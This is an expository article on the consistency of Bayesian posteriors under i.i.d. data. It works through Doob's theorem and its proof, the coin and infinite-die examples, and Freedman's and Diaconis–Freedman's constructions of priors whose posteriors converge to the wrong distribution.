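# Consistency of Bayesian posteriors and predictive distributions under i.i.d. data

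## What it means for a posterior to find the truth

A Bayesian posterior is consistent if it concentrates around the true distribution of the data as the data accumulate. Statisticians care about consistency because an estimation method that fails with unlimited data is hard to defend with limited data. Epistemologists care because it bears on whether people who start with different opinions and reason correctly from the same evidence end up at the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior is consistent for almost every possible true distribution, meaning all except a set to which the prior assigns probability zero. David Freedman proved in the 1960s that these exceptions can still be very numerous.

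The observations X₁, X₂, X₃, … are independent draws from the same unknown probability distribution. Such data are called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A Bayesian has a set of hypotheses about the unknown distribution, one for each value of a parameter θ, and starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ chosen before seeing any data.

### Bayes' rule and a coin

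Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after the data:

posterior probability of θ = (prior probability of θ) × (probability of the data under θ) ÷ (probability of the data, averaged over the prior)

The predictive distribution is the posterior's forecast for the next observation. It averages the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to that observation, weighted by the posterior. It need not match any single hypothesis. For example, if the posterior gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, the predictive probability of heads is 0.6.

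Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads θ, with a uniform prior on [0, 1]. The probability of a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to the same expression, the Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. Thomas Bayes worked out this case in an essay published in 1763, after his death, and *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn, 2022) retells it with billiard balls. Someone places a white ball at random on a table of length 1, then places n red balls at random, and reports only how many red balls lie closer to the cushion than the white one. Each red ball acts as a coin toss, and the white ball's position is the unknown θ.

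The posterior mean is m = (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the predictive probability of heads on the next toss, and the standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 3). After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the mean is 0.667 and the standard deviation is 0.131. After 700 heads in 1,000, they are 0.700 and about 0.014. The uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half with a weight of 2/(n + 2), which has the same effect as adding one head and one tail to the data. That weight is one sixth after 10 tosses and about 0.2% after 1,000. *Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* (2026) uses the term "prior sample size" for the number that plays this role, which is 2 here.

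### Two rival hypotheses

Why the posterior should end up in the right place is easiest to see with only two hypotheses, p and q, when p is true. Dividing Bayes' rule for p by Bayes' rule for q removes the common denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product over observations into a sum:

log posterior odds of p against q = log prior odds + Σ log [p(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ)]

The terms of the sum are i.i.d. When p generates the data, their mean is the expected log likelihood ratio, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q. It is positive whenever p and q differ. By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n converges to this mean, so the sum grows without bound while the prior odds contribute a constant. The posterior odds in favour of p therefore go to infinity with probability one.

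Suppose the truth is a coin with θ = 0.7 and the alternative is a fair coin. Each head adds log 1.4 = 0.336 to the log odds in favour of the truth and each tail subtracts 0.511, for an average gain of 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 per toss. From even prior odds, 7 heads in 10 tosses raise the odds to 2.3 to 1, and 70 heads in 100 raise them to about 3,700 to 1. A person who starts at 1,000 to 1 against the truth needs on average 84 tosses to get back to even. With even prior odds, there is still a 35% chance that the odds favour the fair coin after 10 tosses, but that chance falls to about 2% after 100 tosses and below one in a billion after 1,000.

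The same calculation covers any finite list of hypotheses. Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2019) show this in *Frontiers of Statistics* by comparing each false hypothesis with the true one in turn. The prior must give the true hypothesis positive probability, and each false hypothesis must assign different probabilities to the data than the true one does. Philosophers of science know a similar result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as a criterion of adequacy for a logic of evidence. Under this criterion, the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses should very probably approach 0 as evidence accumulates.

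The argument compares the truth with one rival at a time, so it does not directly extend to infinitely many hypotheses. Evidence favoring the true coin, with θ = 0.7, accumulates about 350 times as slowly against a coin with θ = 0.69 as against a fair one, and even more slowly against closer rivals. A uniform prior also assigns probability zero to the exact value 0.7, as does every posterior computed from it. The posterior can therefore only be expected to concentrate near the truth, and the definition of success has to allow for that.

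### Consistency and support

A posterior is consistent at a truth θ₀ if, when θ₀ generates the data, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀ tends to 1 with probability one. For the coin, a neighbourhood is any interval around θ₀, however narrow. Consistency is a property of a prior and a truth together. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, call a prior consistent without qualification only if it is consistent at every possible truth.

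Finding the truth requires more than a posterior mean that converges to the right value, as *Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* also points out. Kleijn illustrates the difference with a distribution that has half its mass at −1 and half at +1, so its mean is 0 but it has no mass near 0.

A posterior cannot find the truth if the prior rules it out. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 0.6 but the coin has θ = 0.7. The posterior then concentrates near 0.6, the closest value the prior allows, and does so more tightly with further tosses. The support of a prior is the smallest closed set with prior probability one. Every neighbourhood of every point in the support has positive prior probability, even if the point itself has none, so 0.7 is in the support of the uniform prior on [0, 1] but outside the support of the truncated one. Diaconis and Freedman note that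 the posterior for the coin is consistent at θ₀ exactly when θ₀ is in the support, and that the same holds for smooth families with finitely many parameters. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, calls it naive to expect this rule to carry over to richer problems.

### Three senses of "close"

When the hypotheses are whole distributions, "neighbourhood" depends on what it means for two distributions to be close.

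Weak convergence is the most lenient of the usual senses of convergence. A sequence of distributions converges weakly if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit distribution. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give the example of a distribution with all its mass at a point ε, as ε shrinks to 0. The average of a continuous function f is f(ε), which tends to f(0), so these distributions converge weakly to the one with all its mass at 0, even though each of them gives the exact value 0 probability zero and the limit gives it probability one. Diaconis and Freedman define consistency using weak convergence because it is fairly easy to achieve, which makes their examples of failure stronger.

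The Hellinger distance between probability densities p and q is the square root of ∫(√p − √q)². It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to √2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The density 1 + sin(2πmx) on the interval from 0 to 1 is a ripple with m crests. As m grows, the crests and troughs cancel in the average of any continuous function, so the distribution converges weakly to the uniform one, but its Hellinger distance from the uniform density stays at 0.447 for every m. Weak convergence therefore gives little information about the shape of a density, which is the reason *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) gives for going beyond it.

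KL divergence, the average gain per observation in the log odds above, is not a true distance, because it depends on which distribution is the true one and it can be infinite. If the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is a coin with two heads, the divergence is infinite because the first tail rules out the rival. If the coin has two heads and the rival is a fair coin, each toss adds only log 2, about 0.69, and no number of heads rules out the fair coin. Gibbs and Su list inequalities that connect the various measures, including that the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence. Two distributions that are close in KL divergence are therefore close in Hellinger distance, but two that are close in Hellinger distance can have a large or even infinite KL divergence.

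### A truth drawn from the prior, and a truth held fixed

The definition of consistency contains the phrase "with probability one", and there are two probabilities it could refer to.

One probability describes a two-stage experiment that draws θ at random from the prior and then generates the data from that θ. Bayes's billiard table is such an experiment. The other probability takes a particular θ₀ as given and describes only the data. The two differ greatly even for ten tosses of a coin. Averaged over a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11. With θ fixed at 0.7, seven heads have probability 0.27 and no heads about six in a million. Kleijn points out that the data are not i.i.d. under the averaged distribution. With the uniform prior, the first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but two heads in a row have probability 1/3 rather than the 1/4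 that independence would give, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

Write c(θ) for the probability, when θ generates the data, that the posterior converges to θ. Consistency at θ₀ means c(θ₀) = 1. The averaged claim is that the posterior converges with probability one to a parameter drawn from the prior and used to generate the data, which means that the prior-weighted average of c equals 1. Since c never exceeds 1, its average equals 1 only if c(θ) = 1 for every θ outside a set of prior probability zero, called a null set of the prior. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states the theorem in both forms and derives one from the other by this argument. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) also treats the two forms as equivalent.

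The equivalence is exact, but it does not identify the null set, so a statistician with a particular θ₀ in mind cannot use it to determine whether that θ₀ is an exception. The averaged claim also guarantees that the null set is small only as measured by the prior. If a prior puts all its mass on a fair coin, the posterior is certain to find a truth drawn from that prior, but every other coin is an exception. Miller reports this example as a standing criticism of Doob's theorem and replies that it misses the point, because a well-chosen prior can make the set of guaranteed truths very large. The reply is good when there are finitely many parameters, because the null sets of a prior with a positive density everywhere all have zero length, area or volume.

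Which of the two claims matters depends on whether one is a Bayesian or a frequentist. Diaconis and Freedman observe that a Bayesian who holds the prior can be sure the posterior will converge, but that a frequentist, who regards the truth as fixed and judges a method by how often it succeeds, will want to know for which truths it converges. Kleijn uses "Bayesian consistency" only for convergence at almost every truth under the prior, and treats it as the weaker property.

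### The infinite die

For a coin or an ordinary die, the two claims are practically equivalent. They differ when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and the simplest case is a die with a face for every positive integer. A hypothesis is then an infinite list of probabilities θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … that add up to one. The posterior is consistent if, for any number k of faces and any margin of error, the posterior probability that the first k entries are all correct to within that margin tends to 1. Diaconis and Freedman call this setting the simplest natural example of a nonparametric problem, one that no finite set of parameters can describe, and remark that all the paradoxes of inconsistency already appear in it.

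Sets of hypotheses here have no neutral measure of size like length or volume, and Kleijn constructs a prior that shows how misleading the support can then be. The example mixes, with positive weights, one prior for each k that covers all dice with at most k faces. Any distribution on the integers is close to one with finitely many faces, so every neighbourhood of every distribution has positive prior probability and the support is the whole space. But the prior gives probability one to dice with finitely many faces, so the distributions with infinitely many faces form a null set.

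Suppose the truth is the geometric distribution that gives face i the probability 2⁻ⁱ. Cutting it off after face 20 and rescaling yields a hypothesis at a Hellinger distance of about 0.001 from the truth. But the KL divergence from the truth to that hypothesis is infinite, because the hypothesis gives probability zero to throws above 20, which happen about once in a million throws. The divergence to every other die with finitely many faces is also infinite. The geometric distribution is therefore in the support of this prior but outside its KL support, which consists of the distributions for which every KL neighbourhood has positive prior probability. Every finite run of throws has positive probability under the prior, so Bayes' rule never breaks down and its user gets no warning. The averaged claim remains true, but it guarantees nothing about the geometric distribution or any other die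 with infinitely many faces. Convergence at such a truth needs a separate argument, and it can fail. Freedman constructed a prior whose support contains the true distribution but whose posterior converges to a different one.

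## Doob's theorem and its proof

Doob presented his theorem at a small conference in Lyon in the summer of 1948, and the proceedings appeared the following year. According to Locker's *Doob at Lyon* (2009), his lecture was about martingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value, given the past, equals their present value. Doob applied them to the law of large numbers and to "inverse probability", an old name for Bayesian inference. He only outlined the proof of the Bayesian result. Miller calls the outline "hardly even a sketch" and supplies the details, most of which concern a step that looks like a formality.

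### The two parts of the theorem

Let g be any numerical function of the parameter with a finite average under the prior.

The first part of the theorem concerns posterior means. For each g there is a set of parameters with prior probability one such that, when a θ₀ in this set generates the data,

E[g(θ) | X₁, …, Xₙ] → g(θ₀) with probability one.

The second part concerns the whole posterior, which is consistent at every θ₀ in some set of parameters with prior probability one.

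For a coin, taking g(θ) = θ gives the predictive probability of heads. Taking g(θ) = 1 when θ is above one half, and 0 otherwise, gives the posterior probability that the coin favours heads. If the prior is uniform and the coin is exactly fair, this second probability keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, because small random surpluses of heads and tails keep alternating. The exceptions to the first part therefore depend on g, and θ₀ = 1/2 is an exception for this g even though the posterior is consistent there.

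### What the assumptions exclude

The set of possible observations and the set of parameters must both be Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces. A space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and complete if no limit points are missing. Borel sets are those that can be built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. The real line, finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, probability densities with the Hellinger distance and distributions on the line with weak convergence all qualify. The space of bounded infinite sequences, with distance measured by the largest gap between corresponding entries, does not qualify because it is not separable. It contains uncountably many sequences of zeros and ones, and any two of them are at distance 1, so no countable set can come arbitrarily close to them all.

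The probability of each event must also be a measurable function of θ, so that it can be averaged over the prior to give the predictive distribution. This excludes families whose probabilities depend too erratically on θ for that average to be defined. Families that statisticians write down as formulas meet the condition.

Identifiability requires different parameters to give different distributions, and it is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose each observation is normal with mean a + b and variance 1, and the prior makes a and b independent standard normal variables. The data can determine a + b but not a and b separately. If a = 2 and b = 0, the posterior for a converges to a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71 instead of concentrating at 2.

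Doob's theorem does not require the distributions to have densities or to vary continuously with θ, and the prior can be any probability distribution on the parameters.

### Posterior expectations settle down

The proof begins with the fact that, on average, a Bayesian expects the next observation to leave the posterior mean unchanged. For example, with a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior mean of θ is 8/12. The next toss lands heads with predictive probability 8/12, which raises the mean to 9/13, or tails with probability 4/12, which lowers it to 8/13. The average of the two new means, weighted by these probabilities, is again 8/12. The posterior mean of any g behaves in the same way, so it is a martingale under the joint law of parameter and data.

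A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability one, and a betting argument shows why. We can treat the posterior probability of a hypothesis as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true. A trader buys whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sells whenever it rises above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time. One purchase may remain unsold at the end, and it can lose at most 0.4. Because the price is a martingale, the trader's expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed rises is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. With probability one, then, the price crosses from below 0.4 to above 0.6 only finitely many times. The same holds for every pair of rational levels, and a bounded sequence that does not oscillate forever between any two such levels must converge.

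Miller uses a standard extension of this result to unbounded functions g with a finite prior average. The limit is E[g(θ) | X₁, X₂, …], the expectation of g(θ) given the infinite sequence of data.

Convergence does not guarantee that the limit is correct. In the example with the unidentified sum, the posterior mean of a also converges, but to (a + b)/2 rather than to a. The rest of the proof shows that, under the assumptions, the infinite sequence determines θ.

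### The infinite sequence determines the parameter

Suppose the observations are real numbers. For any fixed number q, the law of large numbers implies that the fraction of observations at or below q converges, with probability one, to the true probability of such a value. Because there are only countably many rational numbers, and countably many events of probability one occur together with probability one, this convergence holds for every rational q at once with probability one. Let S(θ) be the set of infinite data sequences in which, for every rational q, the fraction of observations at or below q converges to the probability under θ of a value at or below q. When θ generates the data, the sequence falls in S(θ) with probability one.

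If θ and θ′ are different parameters, identifiability means their distributions differ, and two different distributions on the line give different probabilities for some rational cut-off q. A fraction cannot converge to two limits, so S(θ) and S(θ′) have no sequence in common. Each sequence in one of these sets therefore corresponds to exactly one parameter, which defines a function f from data sequences to parameters. For the coin, f is the limiting share of heads. For observations in other spaces, Miller replaces the rational cut-offs with a countable collection of events, closed under finite intersections, that generates all the others.

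It remains to show that f is measurable. The conditional expectation of g(θ) given the data is by definition a measurable function of the data, so g(f(X₁, X₂, …)) can be that expectation only if it is measurable. For the coin, f is measurable because it is a limit of averages. In general, f has no formula and is defined only by matching infinitely many limits to a parameter.

The Lusin–Souslin theorem fills the gap: a measurable one-to-one map on a Borel set has a Borel image and a measurable inverse. Miller applies it to the map that sends each pair (θ, x), where x is a sequence in S(θ), to x. This map is one-to-one because the sets S(θ) do not overlap, and its inverse recovers θ. The one-to-one condition is essential, since the projection of a Borel set in the plane onto an axis need not be Borel. Doob already noticed that measurability follows from the other hypotheses and, according to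 Locker, found this "somewhat surprising".

Since f recovers θ from the infinite sequence with probability one,

E[g(θ) | X₁, X₂, …] = g(f(X₁, X₂, …)) = g(θ),

and the posterior means converge to the true value of g.

### From the joint law to a fixed truth

So far, "with probability one" refers to the joint law, in which the parameter is drawn from the prior. By Fubini's theorem, which lets one compute a double integral one variable at a time, the joint probability of convergence is the average, weighted by the prior, of the probability of convergence at each fixed true parameter. Since this average equals 1, convergence has probability one at every true parameter outside a set of prior probability zero. This proves the first part of the theorem.

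For the second part, let g(θ) be 1 inside a set C of parameters and 0 outside it, so that its posterior mean is the posterior probability of C. Each C has its own null set of exceptions. A parameter has uncountably many neighbourhoods, and uncountably many null sets can together cover the whole parameter space, as the single points of an interval do under a uniform prior. Separability avoids this problem by supplying a countable base, which is a countable collection of open sets such that every neighbourhood of a point contains a member of the collection around that point. For the coin, the intervals with rational endpoints form such a base. Because the base is countable, the exceptions for all its members together form a null set. At any θ₀ outside this null set, every neighbourhood contains a base set C around θ₀. The posterior probability of C tends to 1, so the posterior probability of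 the neighbourhood does too.

The null set in this proof contains every parameter at which the posterior is inconsistent, but it can also contain parameters at which the posterior is consistent. If the prior on a coin's θ is uniform and the true θ is a rational number a strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior probability of an interval that starts at a keeps fluctuating, just as it did at one half. The proof therefore discards all of these rational numbers, although the posterior is consistent at each of them.

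### Countable lists and finitely many parameters

A hypothesis with positive prior probability cannot belong to a set of prior probability zero. So if the prior is concentrated on a countable list of hypotheses and gives each one positive probability, the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis on the list. Comparing the truth with one rival at a time proves this only for finite lists.

Suppose a prior gives positive probability to every fraction between 0 and 1, and the coin has θ = 7/10. The first part of the theorem, with g equal to 1 at 7/10 and 0 elsewhere, shows that the posterior probability of exactly 7/10 tends to 1, even though infinitely many other fractions lie within any given distance of it. The hypotheses that people can write down in a language with a finite alphabet also form a countable list, so a prior that gives each of them positive probability leads to a consistent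 posterior if one of them is true.

If instead θ = 1/√2, the theorem does not apply, because this prior gives the irrational numbers probability zero. The posterior still concentrates around 1/√2, by a separate result that a coin's posterior is consistent at every point in the prior's support. But after any number of tosses, the posterior gives probability zero to the true statement that θ is irrational.

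With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have volume zero. Miller points out that this extends to countable unions of finite-dimensional spaces, and that Agostino Nobile used it in a 1994 thesis to prove consistency for finite mixture models. Such a model describes a population as a mixture of k groups, where k is unknown. If the groups are normal, there are k means, k variances and k − 1 free weights, so each k has 3k − 1 parameters. The prior gives every k a positive probability and has a positive density over the parameters for that k. Swapping the labels of two groups leaves the distribution unchanged, so identifiability requires a fixed order, for example by mean and then by variance. It also requires positive weights and distinct groups. The theorem then guarantees that, for each k, the posterior concentrates on the correct number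 of groups and their parameters, except for parameter values in a set of volume zero.

A set of volume zero can still contain the case of most interest. Suppose a trial compares two treatments with unknown success rates θ₁ and θ₂. The pairs with θ₁ = θ₂ form a line across the unit square, which has zero area. If the prior has a density on the square, Doob's theorem therefore does not determine whether the posterior is consistent when the treatments are equally good, although other theorems for smooth families do. If the prior also gives the line positive probability, spread along it with a positive density, then at almost every point on the line the posterior is consistent and the posterior probability that θ₁ = θ₂ tends to 1.

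### The prior concentrated on one point

Because the theorem places no restriction on the prior, it holds trivially for a prior with all its mass on one point. Miller traces this objection to a 1999 paper by Andrew Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman. Liang (2022) uses the same example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* to warn students that the exception for null sets is not as harmless as it looks.

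Miller replies that one should choose a better prior. This works here because the prior's support is a single point, so the defect is visible before any data arrive. But Miller concedes that the criticism is valid for anyone who asks about one particular truth, and that in infinitely many dimensions there can be very many exceptions even when the prior seems well chosen. The prior that uses only dice with finitely many faces is an example, since its support does not reveal the defect.

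### When some method can find the parameter

The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption only to apply the law of large numbers, which shows that the infinite data sequence determines θ. In *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008) extend this observation to an equivalence that also covers data that are not i.i.d. The posterior is consistent at almost every θ exactly when each parameter in some set of prior probability one can be assigned a set of data sequences that has probability one under that parameter and does not overlap the set assigned to any other. The sets must also fit together measurably.

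Choi and Ramamoorthi give a regression in which this fails. Each observation is Yᵢ = βxᵢ plus standard normal noise, with known numbers xᵢ whose squares have a finite sum. Take xᵢ = 1/i and a standard normal prior for the slope β. The posterior variance after n observations is 1/(1 + x₁² + … + xₙ²), which tends to 0.378, so the standard deviation never falls below 0.61. The posterior mean still converges, because it is a martingale, but not to β. The later observations contain so little information that even the infinite sequence does not determine the slope. Choi and Ramamoorthi also prove a Doob-type theorem for a line with unknown intercept and slope, and noise with an unknown symmetric density that is continuous and positive at zero. It holds if, for some ε > 0, infinitely many of the xᵢ are above ε and infinitely many are below −ε.

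In *Consistent Estimates and Zero-One Sets* (1964), Leo Breiman, Lucien Le Cam and Lorraine Schwartz related consistent estimation to zero-one sets, which are events about the infinite data sequence that have probability 0 or 1 under each hypothesis. For the coin, the event that the limiting share of heads is below one half has probability 1 when θ < 1/2 and probability 0 otherwise, so it shows whether θ < 1/2. If every set in a countable base for the parameter space has an event that shows in this way whether θ is in the set, the events together determine θ, and Doob's argument works even if the data are not i.i.d. In the regression with xᵢ = 1/i, any event with probability 1 under one slope has probability 1 under every slope, so no event separates two slopes.

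Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, reaches a similar conclusion using statistical tests, which are rules for deciding from n observations whether the truth lies in a set V. The posterior distinguishes V from its complement at almost every truth if and only if there are tests whose error probability, averaged over the prior, tends to zero. For i.i.d. data on suitable spaces, such tests exist for every Borel set V, which gives another proof of Doob's theorem. They are much easier to find than tests whose worst-case error tends to zero, because a few truths near the boundary of V can keep the worst-case error high.

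In practice, all these results mean that if any method can recover the parameter from unlimited data, a Bayesian's posterior also recovers it, except on a set of parameter values that has probability zero under the Bayesian's own prior.

### No speed of convergence

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no rate could hold for all priors. Suppose each observation consists of a randomly chosen question number and the correct yes-or-no answer to that question. The unknown parameter is the infinite list of answers, and the prior treats them as independent fair coin tosses. The probability that a question number exceeds k is 1/log₂(k + 2). Every question eventually comes up, so the posterior is consistent at every list. But the forecast for a question that has not yet come up is still fifty-fifty. The average probability that the next question is new remains above one in ten after 1,000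 observations and above one in twenty after a million. Learning is slower still if the probability of exceeding k declines more slowly.

Choi and Ramamoorthi found a subtler case by starting from a prior whose posterior fails to converge to a density f₀ in the Hellinger sense, even though f₀ is in the prior's KL support. They then move half of the prior mass onto f₀. Since f₀ now has positive prior probability, Doob's theorem guarantees that the posterior converges to it. But the posterior probability outside some neighbourhood of f₀ cannot fall exponentially fast, because if it did, a theorem of Barron's would imply that the original prior was also consistent at f₀. This surprised them because they had expected consistency under i.i.d. data always to come with an exponential rate.

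### Unknown densities

Lijoi, Prünster and Walker (2004), in *Extending Doob's consistency theorem to nonparametric densities*, extend the theorem to priors over probability densities. They argue that Doob's original hypotheses do not cover this case, because a sequence of distributions with densities can converge to one that has none. Miller's version does cover it, since densities with the Hellinger distance form a complete separable metric space. The 2004 proof is still of interest because it works directly with forecasts.

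For any set A of densities, the proof compares the overall predictive density with the one that uses only the part of the posterior inside A. Let h be half the squared Hellinger distance between the two. Given the data so far, the expected square root of A's posterior probability after the next observation is its current value times 1 − h. This square root starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the expected decreases sum to at most 1. Hence either A's posterior probability or h tends to zero. Applying this result to ever smaller sets that keep some posterior probability shows that the predictive density converges to a single density, and that the posterior concentrates there too. Given that density, the data are i.i.d. draws from it.

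Lijoi and colleagues defend the use of the joint law by considering how to choose a sample size. Before any data exist, a Bayesian can compute the expected benefit of n observations only by averaging over the prior. Their theorem implies that, for a finite set of actions and a bounded utility that varies continuously with the true density, this expected benefit approaches that of someone who knows the density as n grows. Exceptions with prior probability zero do not affect the average.

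They also claim that the squared Hellinger distance between the forecast and the truth, averaged over the first N observations, shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√N when the truth is drawn from the prior. The example with the questions contradicts this, since its forecasts improve only at a rate of about 1/log N. Their proof relies on small sets of densities that depend only on the data so far and always contain the truth, but such sets need not exist.

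They also address the concern about large null sets by requiring the prior to give positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood of every density, which they verify for several common priors. They say that the exceptions are then only isolated single densities. The condition prevents a null set from containing a whole neighbourhood, but the null set can still have members in every neighbourhood. For example, the prior on dice with finitely many faces meets the condition, because weak and Hellinger convergence coincide for distributions on the positive integers. Its null set contains every die with infinitely many faces, and there are such dice arbitrarily close to any die.

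## Freedman's theorems for data with infinitely many possible values

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman (1963) asked which truths belong to Doob's null set when the data are i.i.d. draws from a finite or countable list of values, the simplest data for which the question arises.

### Finitely many values

If the data can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent at exactly the truths in the support of the prior. The same rule holds for a coin, and consistency fails at truths outside the support for the same reason.

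Suppose the data are throws of a die with k faces, and the true face probabilities θ lie in the support of the prior. After a large number n of throws, the log likelihood ratio in favour of θ over another die θ′ is close to n times the KL divergence from θ to θ′. Outside any neighbourhood U of θ, this divergence is at least some positive number δ. Because the dice have the same k faces, the divergence varies continuously near θ, where it falls to zero, so it stays below δ/2 on some smaller neighbourhood V of θ. V has positive prior probability because θ is in the support. The posterior odds of everything outside U against V therefore shrink roughly like e^(−nδ/2).

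Diaconis and Freedman later proved a stronger result for such dice in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990). If a prior gives enough probability to every reasonable region, its posterior concentrates near the observed proportions for every possible sequence of throws, so there is no exceptional set.

The argument fails for the infinite die because V, like every neighbourhood of θ, restricts the probabilities of only finitely many faces. It therefore contains dice at infinite KL divergence from θ. A prior can give V positive probability but put all of it on dice that the data will eventually refute.

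### The wrong geometric distribution

Freedman used this gap to construct a prior that gives an inconsistent posterior. In his best-known example, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. Every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability, yet with probability one the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. If the parameter is the chance of stopping at each step, the true distribution has mean 4 and the limiting one has mean 4/3.

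A simplified version of the construction shows how this can happen. Half of the prior weight goes to the wrong distribution, which assigns face i the probability (3/4)(1/4)ⁱ⁻¹, and the other half is divided among truncated copies of the truth. The m-th copy has only the faces 1 to m, with their true probabilities rescaled to add up to one, and its prior weight is proportional to exp(−2ᵐ). The copies converge to the truth as m grows, so the truth is in the prior's support.

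A throw of face 10 rules out every copy with fewer than ten faces. The remaining copies fit the data well, and each throw on average multiplies the likelihood of the truth by 9 relative to the wrong distribution. But after ten throws the median of the largest face is 10, and the copies with at least ten faces started with a combined prior weight of only about e⁻¹⁰²². The evidence in their favour is a factor of about 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion, so their odds against the wrong distribution are still roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. More data makes this worse, because the largest face in n throws is typically about 3.5 log n, so the prior weight of the remaining copies falls like exp(−n^2.4), which is faster than 9ⁿ grows.

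Freedman's theorem is much more general and applies whenever the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values. For any other distribution on the integers, which we can call the target, there is a prior whose support contains the truth but whose posterior converges to the target with probability one. If the target gives probability zero to values that occur, a single throw of such a value would rule it out, so the prior in Kleijn's account of the proof uses a sequence of hypotheses that approach the target without reaching it. The target can even be a list of probabilities that adds up to less than one. In the extreme case every entry is zero, and the posterior probability moves to dice that favour ever higher faces, so the forecast probability of any particular face tends to zero.

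Freedman traced the failure to the tails. At any time the data contain information about only finitely many values, but the posterior is a distribution over the probabilities of all of them. In his words, if the prior has "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails, disaster ensues."

According to Kleijn, Lorraine Schwartz had found unexpected inconsistency earlier, but Freedman's example made the problem famous. Some statisticians objected that one must know the true distribution to build such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman wrote that the 1963 priors were constructed "with malice aforethought", and that Bayesians usually reacted with disbelief that anyone would use one.

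### One extra hypothesis

Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, answered this objection with a prior that looks much more natural. It puts half its probability on a single distribution φ and spreads the other half over all distributions on the positive integers.

The spread-out half comes from breaking a stick of length 1. Break the stick at a uniformly random point and let the length of the first piece be the probability of face 1. Break the remainder at a uniformly random proportion of its length to get the probability of face 2, and continue in this way. If S₁, S₂, … are the proportions cut off, then

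θ₁ = S₁, θ₂ = S₂(1 − S₁), θ₃ = S₃(1 − S₂)(1 − S₁), …

Because the cuts are independent, this prior is tail-free. It gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution, and on its own it is consistent whatever the true distribution is.

Suppose that the truth θ and the extra hypothesis φ both assign probability 1/(i (log i)²) to each face i from 4 upwards, with natural logarithms. These probabilities add up to about 0.793. The first three faces share the remaining 0.207, and the two distributions differ only on those faces. Under θ, face 1 has probability 0.187 and faces 2 and 3 have 0.01 each. Under φ, the probabilities of faces 1 and 3 are exchanged. Face 1 therefore comes up far more often than φ predicts, and a tally of the throws will soon show this. Each throw adds 0.52 on average to the log odds of θ against φ, so 20 throws typically multiply the odds by about 30,000.

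But θ itself has prior probability zero. Its neighbours in the stick-breaking half have to compete with φ, and they do very badly on the largest throw. Let M be the largest face thrown, nᵢ the number of throws that show face i, and mᵢ the number that show a higher face. Averaged over the cuts, the stick-breaking half gives the data the probability

∏ᵢ ∫₀¹ s^(nᵢ) (1 − s)^(mᵢ) ds ≤ 2^(−M).

The product has one factor for each face. For every face below M, at least one throw was higher, so the integrand is at most 1 − s and the integral is at most 1/2. For face M, the integrand is at most s, so the integral is also at most 1/2. Faces above M contribute a factor of 1.

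Under φ, no face up to M has a smaller probability than M itself, once M is larger than about 15. The n throws therefore have a probability of at least φ(M)ⁿ. Because the two halves have equal prior weight, the posterior odds of the stick-breaking half against φ are at most

2^(−M) × (M (log M)²)ⁿ.

The outcome depends on how large M is compared with n. The probability that a throw exceeds x is about 1/log x, which falls slowly as x grows. One throw in ten exceeds e¹⁰, about 22,000, and one in thirty exceeds e³⁰, about 10 trillion. For n = 20, the median of the largest throw solves (1 − 1/log M)²⁰ = 1/2, which gives log M = 29.4 and M ≈ 5.6 × 10¹². At this value the second factor in the bound is about 10³¹⁴, but the first is 2 to the power of minus 5.6 trillion, a decimal with about 1.7 trillion zeros after the point. So after 20 throws the Bayesian is almost certain of φ, and would be even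 if the prior probability of φ had been 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of one half.

This continues with probability one because the largest of n throws stays below exp(n/(2 log n)) with probability at most about 1/n². The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so with probability one the largest throw stays below that level for only finitely many n. From some point on, M is at least exp(n/(2 log n)), so M is far larger than n log M. The bound therefore tends to zero, and the posterior converges to φ. This happens because, relative to the truth, φ loses a factor that is exponential in n, while the stick-breaking half loses a factor that is exponential in M, and M itself grows almost exponentially in n.

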